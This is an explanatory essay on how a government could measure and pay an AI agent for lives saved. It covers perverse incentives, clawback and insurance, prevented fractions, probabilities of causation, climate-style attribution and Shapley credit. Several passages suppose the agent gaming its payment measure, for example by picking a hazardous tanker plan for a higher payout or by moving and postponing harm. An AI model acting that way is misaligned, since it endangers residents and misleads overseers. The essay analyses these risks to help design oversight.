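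Safety determined a quarter of the target bonus for Transocean's executives, and half of that depended on this rate. The 2010 result was 0.74 against a target of 0.73, which paid about 97% of the target amount for that measure on the plan's sliding scale. Weaker results elsewhere helped reduce the whole bonus to 44.8% of its target. The other safety measure was meant to reflect how severe incidents could have been. The SEC asked how Deepwater Horizon's score on it compared with those of the company's roughly 120 other rigs.

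The previous year's figures had been a warning. Transocean reported a record low injury rate of 0.77 for 2009, when four employees died in accidents on its rigs. The SEC asked why the board's pay committee had withheld bonuses because of deaths in 2008 and 2009 but awarded them for safety in 2010. As at Texas City, the injury rate could improve without any reduction in the danger of an explosion.

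### Does paying for past success reward gambles?

In an impact market, investors buy shares in a charitable project before it starts, and donors buy the shares from them if it succeeds, as *Impact Markets* explains. Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* that this rewards dangerous gambles. Investors lose the same amount whether a project does enormous harm or has no effect, because the shares are worth nothing either way. They may therefore fund a project that everyone expects to do more harm than good, because they profit if it goes well.

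A commenter on the post describes a project with a 50% chance of saving one life and a 50% chance of killing two people. On average it loses half a life, but its shares still have value because donors might buy them after a success. Betting against the shares doesn't correct the price, because if a harmful project has a 10% chance of ending up worth $1 million to donors, its shares are worth $100,000 to an investor.

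One proposed safeguard is for donors to pay no more than a project seemed to be worth when it began. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that this would work, because a single careless donor can set the price and people tend to think a successful gamble was wiser than it was.

The team running one such market, Impact Markets, replied that prizes already reward people for results and don't seem to cause catastrophes routinely. That is weak evidence about rare disasters, for the same reason that three quiet years are. The team argues more convincingly that it can delete risky projects and cap earnings because it controls the market. The region's government has even more control because it is the only buyer. It could pay only for results from plans that independent reviewers had approved in advance.

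Other commenters suggested that project founders put up a deposit that they would lose if the project did harm, or buy insurance against the full cost of any harm. A large deposit could deter good but risky projects, and founders might move to a market that didn't require one.

### Comparing the remedies

Suppose the supplier can choose between the tanker plan and a safe plan that saves six lives a year. Under the three-year contract, the safe plan would earn about $7 million on average, while the tanker plan would earn about $11 million if no disaster happens.

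The government could extend the contract, or hold back the payment and cancel it if a disaster happens. But the tanker plan has an 82% chance of going ten years without a disaster. If we ignore interest, the government would have to hold the money until about 21 years after the start for the safe plan to pay better. Holding back payment works better against harm that appears within a few years, such as deaths on worn roads.

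Under clawback, the government pays first and recovers the money later. This creates the same incentive only if the supplier still exists and can repay the money. Foster and Young observe that a manager whose fund crashes can start another under a new name.

These remedies can take back no more than the supplier was paid, but making it liable for later disasters can take more. The tanker plan would be less profitable than the safe one over three years only if the supplier lost roughly $50 million after a disaster, on top of its payment. If its only alternative was an agent that did nothing, it would have to lose about $160 million. A small company would go bankrupt before paying that much, so the government would need to require a deposit or insurance.

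Insurance has the advantage that its price depends on the risk before anything goes wrong. At the contract's rate of $1 million per death, the gas disaster would cost an insurer an average of $16 million a year. Three years of premiums would exceed the contract's maximum payment of $18 million, so the supplier would abandon the plan. This works only if the insurer discovers the risk, and to do that it would have to inspect the agent's plans as carefully as the overseer would.

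Measuring wider outcomes, such as deaths in neighbouring regions and overdue repairs, can reveal harm that the agent moved or postponed. Somebody would still have to think of measuring tanker traffic near homes to detect the tanker risk.

Limits on the agent's actions take effect before anyone is hurt. The contract could forbid the agent to reroute dangerous goods or cut inspections without permission. This list will miss some dangers, so the contract should also require an independent engineer to approve any plan whose worst plausible accident could kill more than about 20 people. Reviews would delay some useful work, and the engineer could misjudge a risk. But the government can wait a few weeks for a new tanker route, and it would need centuries of death counts to learn as much about the danger as it would from a review.

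## Deciding how much of the change the agent caused

Suppose the audits find no false records and no hidden danger, and the comparison regions show that 40 people would have died in the example region without the agent. The fall to 31 is then real, but the overseer may still have to say how many deaths the agent prevented, whether it saved a particular person, and how to divide the credit if a hospital improved its trauma care in the same year. These questions need different calculations, and data sufficient to answer one may not be sufficient to answer another.

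### The share of deaths prevented

The prevented fraction is the share of expected deaths that did not happen:

(40 − 31) ÷ 40 = 22.5%

The denominator is 40, although nobody observed 40 deaths. *Use of the prevented fraction for the population to determine deaths averted* (Strain, Brage and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a discount. A shopper who pays £0.80 for a £1 item has saved 20%, even though they never paid the £1. The paper uses the prevented fraction, a measure that dates from 1974, to estimate how many early deaths people already avoid by being physically active. The median across countries was 15.0%, and the total was about 3.9 million deaths averted a year.

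That 15.0% compares the real world with one in which nobody gets the recommended exercise. When Strain and colleagues assumed that 54.3% of people would be active anyway, the median fell to 4.5%. The overseer faces a similar choice. Without the agent, the government might have spent the same money on road engineers who would have cut deaths to 35. Compared with the engineers, the agent prevented four deaths, or 11%. A comparison with regions that had no extra budget would give the larger figure, so the contract should specify which alternative the agent will be measured against.

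The total number of deaths prevented also depends on when counting stops, because everyone dies eventually. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* distinguishes people who got a disease when they did because of an exposure from people who, without the exposure, would not have got it at all during the study. The same distinction applies to prevention. If a heat alert keeps a frail man alive in July but he dies in September, it prevented a death if counting stops in August, but not if it stops in December. The end date matters less for road deaths, because many victims would otherwise have lived for decades.

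An overall figure can also hide harm to one group, as with the pedestrians killed by faster traffic. Suppose the 40 expected deaths included ten among people over 70, and the agent raised those to 13 while cutting deaths among younger people from 30 to 18. The prevented fraction is then 40% for younger people and minus 30% for older ones. Weighting each figure by the group's share of expected deaths gives 22.5% again. Gonçalves and Suzuki (2026), in *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions*, advise researchers to consider reporting such measures by group. They studied the preventable fraction, the share of observed cases that would disappear if everyone received a treatment. In their invented trial, it was 23% overall but only 14% in a group containing a fifth of the patients.

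### How many people the agent saved

The nine prevented deaths are a net figure. The agent may have saved more than nine people and killed others who would have lived. To find the possible numbers, we can sort the region's million residents by what happens to them with and without the agent. Let S be the number it saved, K the number it killed, and E the number who die either way. Then

S + E = 40 (deaths without the agent)

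K + E = 31 (deaths with the agent)

Subtracting gives S − K = 9. Since K can't be negative, S is at least 9, and since E can't be negative, S is at most 40. All of these combinations fit the same totals:

| Saved by the agent | Killed by the agent | Die either way |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 31 |
| 20 | 11 | 20 |
| 40 | 31 | 0 |

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, give the general rule. If the death rate is p₀ without the agent and p₁ with it, the probability that a given resident would die without the agent and live with it is between

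max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Here that means between 9 and 40 in a million. Tian and Pearl showed that the two death rates alone can't give a narrower range. Even a perfect trial covering thousands of regions would leave the range just as wide, because nobody can observe the same resident both with and without the agent. Yamada and Kuroki (2017), in *Counterfactual-Based Prevented and Preventable Proportions*, warn that most formulas for prevented fractions don't give a proportion of people unless further assumptions hold.

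The simplest such assumption is that the agent never kills anyone who would have lived. Tian and Pearl call this monotonicity, and it makes the number saved exactly nine. It may be reasonable for an agent that only sends ambulances sooner, but it is hard to believe for one that manages a whole road network. A fatal crash often depends on two vehicles reaching the same spot in the same second, so an agent that retimes every traffic light will change who crashes, even if no junction becomes more dangerous. The agent therefore probably saves well over nine people, but many of those it "kills" would die because of chance changes in timing and not because of a bad decision, which makes the net figure of nine the better measure for payment.

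Data on groups can narrow the range without that assumption. In the example with older and younger residents, the agent must have saved at least 12 younger people and killed at least 3 older ones. This raises the minimum number saved from 9 to 12 and leaves the maximum at 40.

Another way is to combine a trial with records of people who were free to choose. Suppose the agent offers drivers a route-planning app. In a trial, 40 drivers per million die without the app and 31 with it, but when similar drivers can choose whether to use it, 20 per million die. If the app never harmed anyone, letting people refuse it could not bring deaths below 31 per million. Tian and Pearl's formulas imply that if everyone used the app, it would save at least 20 people per million and kill at least 11. This approach works only for things that people can accept or refuse, which rules out most changes to a road.

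Researchers are also looking for assumptions weaker than a total absence of harm. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (Hashimoto, Kawakami and Tian, 2026) proposes new families of monotonicity assumptions for treatments and outcomes that fall into separate categories, such as slight, serious or fatal road injuries.

All these calculations treat 40 and 31 as the true rates, so they leave out sampling error. One year's result is compatible with no fall in the true rate, so the minimum number saved could be zero. *A Matching Based Theoretical Framework for Estimating Probability of Causation* (Dey and Mockus, 2018) adds that these methods are extremely sensitive to small data errors when events are rare. Three misrecorded deaths among a million residents would change the region's minimum from nine to six.

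### Whether the agent saved or killed a particular person

Nobody can identify the people the agent saved. A randomly chosen survivor has between a 9 and a 40 in a million chance of being one of them. Now suppose a woman dies in a similar region that chose not to have an agent, and her family asks whether one would have saved her. The chance that it would have is at least the prevented fraction, 9 ÷ 40 or 22.5%, and could be as high as 100%.

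The family of a 75-year-old killed in the agent's own region might ask whether the agent caused her death. Deaths in her age group rose from 10 to 13, so the probability that it did is at least 3 ÷ 13, or 23%, and could again be as high as 100%. A civil court would usually require more than 50%. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required the risk to have more than doubled, which here would mean more than 20 deaths. They show that a doubled risk guarantees a probability of at least 50%, but that the probability can also exceed 50% when the risk has risen less, so the courts' rule is cautious.

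The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark objected to using such figures in court, because evidence about a population leaves out much of what is particular to one plaintiff. Tian and Pearl replied that if we knew every detail of a case, the probability would be either zero or one. They argued that the law requires a judgement based on the most specific features for which reliable data exist. For the overseer, those would include the details in the crash file. If the woman died where the agent had just removed a pedestrian crossing, that fact is much more informative than the average for her age group.

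### Attributing a single disaster

Climate scientists have to judge single events too, and they have only one Earth to observe. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, describe how they can do it with two modelled worlds:

1. Define the event, such as a European summer at least 1.6°C warmer than normal.
2. Run a climate model many times with human emissions, and estimate the event's probability, p₁.
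3. Run it again without the emissions to get p₀.
4. Calculate 1 − p₀ ÷ p₁, the probability that emissions were a necessary cause, meaning that the event would not have happened without them.
5. Calculate 1 − (1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀), the probability that they were a sufficient cause, meaning that adding them to a world without the event would have produced it.

These formulas are exact if emissions never prevent an event that would otherwise have happened. Without that assumption they give minimum values.

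To distinguish necessary causes from sufficient ones, Hannart and colleagues imagine someone who fires a gun in a place that looks deserted and hits a person a kilometre away. The shot was necessary for the injury but far from sufficient, since nearly all such shots would miss. Emissions played a similar role in the 2003 heatwave. If the heatwave's yearly probability was 1 in 125 with emissions and 1 in 1,250 without them, emissions had a 90% chance of being necessary and a 0.7% chance of being sufficient. The researchers chose those yearly probabilities from wide, overlapping ranges, so the 90% is only an illustration.

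The answer also depends on how the event is defined. If the event is at least one such summer in 200 years, emissions have about an 80% chance of being a necessary cause and about the same chance of being a sufficient one. That calculation assumes a constant yearly risk, which Hannart and colleagues call unrealistic.

An averted disaster is an event that didn't happen, and Hannart and colleagues point out that the absence of a rare event seldom has a necessary cause, because the event probably wouldn't have happened anyway. Suppose the chance of a serious tunnel fire is 5% a year and the agent halves it. The chance of a year without one rises from 95% to 97.5%, so the probability that the agent was necessary for one fire-free year is 1 − 0.95 ÷ 0.975, or under 3%. The probability that it was necessary for 20 fire-free years in a row is still only about 40%, even though we assumed that the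 agent works.

The method is much more useful when the danger arrives. Suppose a severe storm hits a town where the agent has installed flood barriers, and the town stays dry. In a flood model of that storm, the town stays dry in 95 of 100 runs with the barriers and 10 of 100 without them. The probability that the barriers were necessary is then 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or 89%. If the same runs average 12 deaths without the barriers and one with them, the estimate is about 11 lives saved.

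To do this, the overseer would need a flood model that had correctly predicted past floods, and someone other than the supplier to run it. Hannart and colleagues note that climate researchers can usually simulate each world only 10 to 100 times, too few for events that happen once in centuries, and that errors in the model add further uncertainty. The overseer should define in advance what counts as a severe storm and analyse every storm that qualifies. Otherwise, the supplier will suggest the storms in which its barriers held. The measure must also be able to show if the agent raised the risk. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) uses a ratio that covers human influences that make extreme events more or less likely.

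### Dividing the credit

Now suppose the region upgraded its hospital in the same year as it hired the agent. Some of the crashes that the agent prevents would have injured people whom the better hospital could have saved, so the two benefits overlap:

| What the region has | Deaths | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 0 |
| The agent only | 34 | 6 |
| The hospital upgrade only | 34 | 6 |
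| Both | 31 | 9 |

The agent's but-for credit is the number of additional people who would have died if the region had everything except the agent. That number is three, and the hospital's but-for credit is also three, so three of the nine lives saved are credited to neither.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides credit for all nine lives saved among the causes. Each cause's credit is the average of what it contributes when the causes are added one at a time, in every possible order. The agent contributes six lives if it comes first and three if it comes after the hospital upgrade, so it gets credit for 4.5, and the upgrade gets the other 4.5.

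But-for credit is the right measure for deciding whether to keep the agent. If the same money would pay for new crossings that save four lives on top of the hospital's six, the government should buy the crossings, because the agent adds only three. If the government compared those four lives with the agent's Shapley value of 4.5, it would wrongly keep the agent.

But-for credit can give absurd results when it is used to divide a payment. If the agent and the hospital could each have saved all nine people alone, neither would get any credit. If neither could have saved anyone without the other, each would get credit for all nine, and a government paying $1 million per life would pay $18 million for nine lives. The Shapley value gives each of them credit for 4.5 lives in both cases. Shapley shares always add up to the total, and causes that contribute equally get equal shares.

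However, the Shapley value depends on how people list the causes. Suppose the hospital upgrade consists of a trauma unit and a helicopter, and neither saves anyone without the other. If the parties list them as two causes instead of one, the agent's credit rises from 4.5 to 5, even though the roads and the hospital haven't changed. The parties should therefore agree on the list before anyone knows the results.

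The Shapley value also requires more evidence than the but-for figure. Comparison regions that have upgraded their hospitals can show what the agent adds, but the Shapley value also needs results from regions with only the agent and regions with neither. With ten causes, there would be 1,024 combinations. The but-for figure is also hard to measure when benefits overlap, because the agent's added effect is smaller. Detecting a fall from 34 deaths to 31 with 80% power would take about 57 regions in each group for a year, compared with nine for a fall from 40 to 32.

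### Tracing the result to the agent's actions

An overseer may also want to know which of the agent's actions saved lives, so that other regions can copy them. An action often works through what other people do next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate that part of an action's effect from the rest. In one test, a simulated clinician and an AI assistant treated a patient with sepsis, and the treatment failed. The researchers estimated an 82% chance that treatment would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given a different treatment.

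The researchers attributed about 46% of that effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the other 54% to changes in the patient's condition. They then used the Shapley value to divide the 46% between the clinician and the AI. In the region, a similar analysis might divide the effect of a new patrol plan between the agent and the police who carried it out. But the method needs a complete causal model, which the researchers had because they used a simulator. It also needs an assumption about how chance would have played out under the other action, which records of what happened can't confirm.

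Software researchers can often test an action directly by changing it and running the task again. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) took records of agents that had failed at maths, coding, web research and medical questions. They replaced one step at a time, trying up to three alternatives for each, and checked whether the agent then succeeded. This repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. For tasks they couldn't easily re-run, they used a language model to predict the result. In a manual check of repairs on the two web-browsing benchmarks, 86% and 91% were valid. The model proposing the repairs had seen the correct answer. Without the answer, performance on the hardest web questions fell by 21 percentage points.

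The overseer has no correct answer to supply and can't re-run the year. The overseer also wants to explain a success, but CausalFlow explains only failures.

Reading the log without re-running anything is less reliable. Bonagiri and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on which leading models identified the step responsible for a failure only 14.2% of the time. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) set a related task in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, using 1,351 agent records in which annotators had marked the main cause of a particular action. One simple method measured how much more likely the action became as a model read each part of the record, and ranked the marked cause first in 37% of cases. Another, which removed one part at a time, did so in 54%.

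Both methods did worse when the cause came further back in the record. For unsafe actions, the removal method found 85% of causes that came immediately before the action but only 37% of earlier ones. The longest record had only 97 parts. Chen and colleagues tested only simple methods, so others may do much better. They acknowledge that language models helped write the annotations and that some records have other plausible explanations. Even a perfect method of this kind would show why the agent moved a patrol, but not whether moving it saved anyone.

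To estimate how much of the change the agent caused, the overseer needs evidence from the roads, and the agent can help by acting in a random order. If it plans to rebuild 24 junctions, for example, a lottery can decide which 12 it rebuilds first, and the overseer can then compare serious injuries at the two sets. If each set would normally have 20 a year, detecting even a halving with 80% power would take about two and a half years, and the other 12 junctions would have to wait that long to be rebuilt. With so few injuries, the overseer can usually test only large groups of similar actions, such as all the rebuilt junctions in 20 regions, rather than single decisions.
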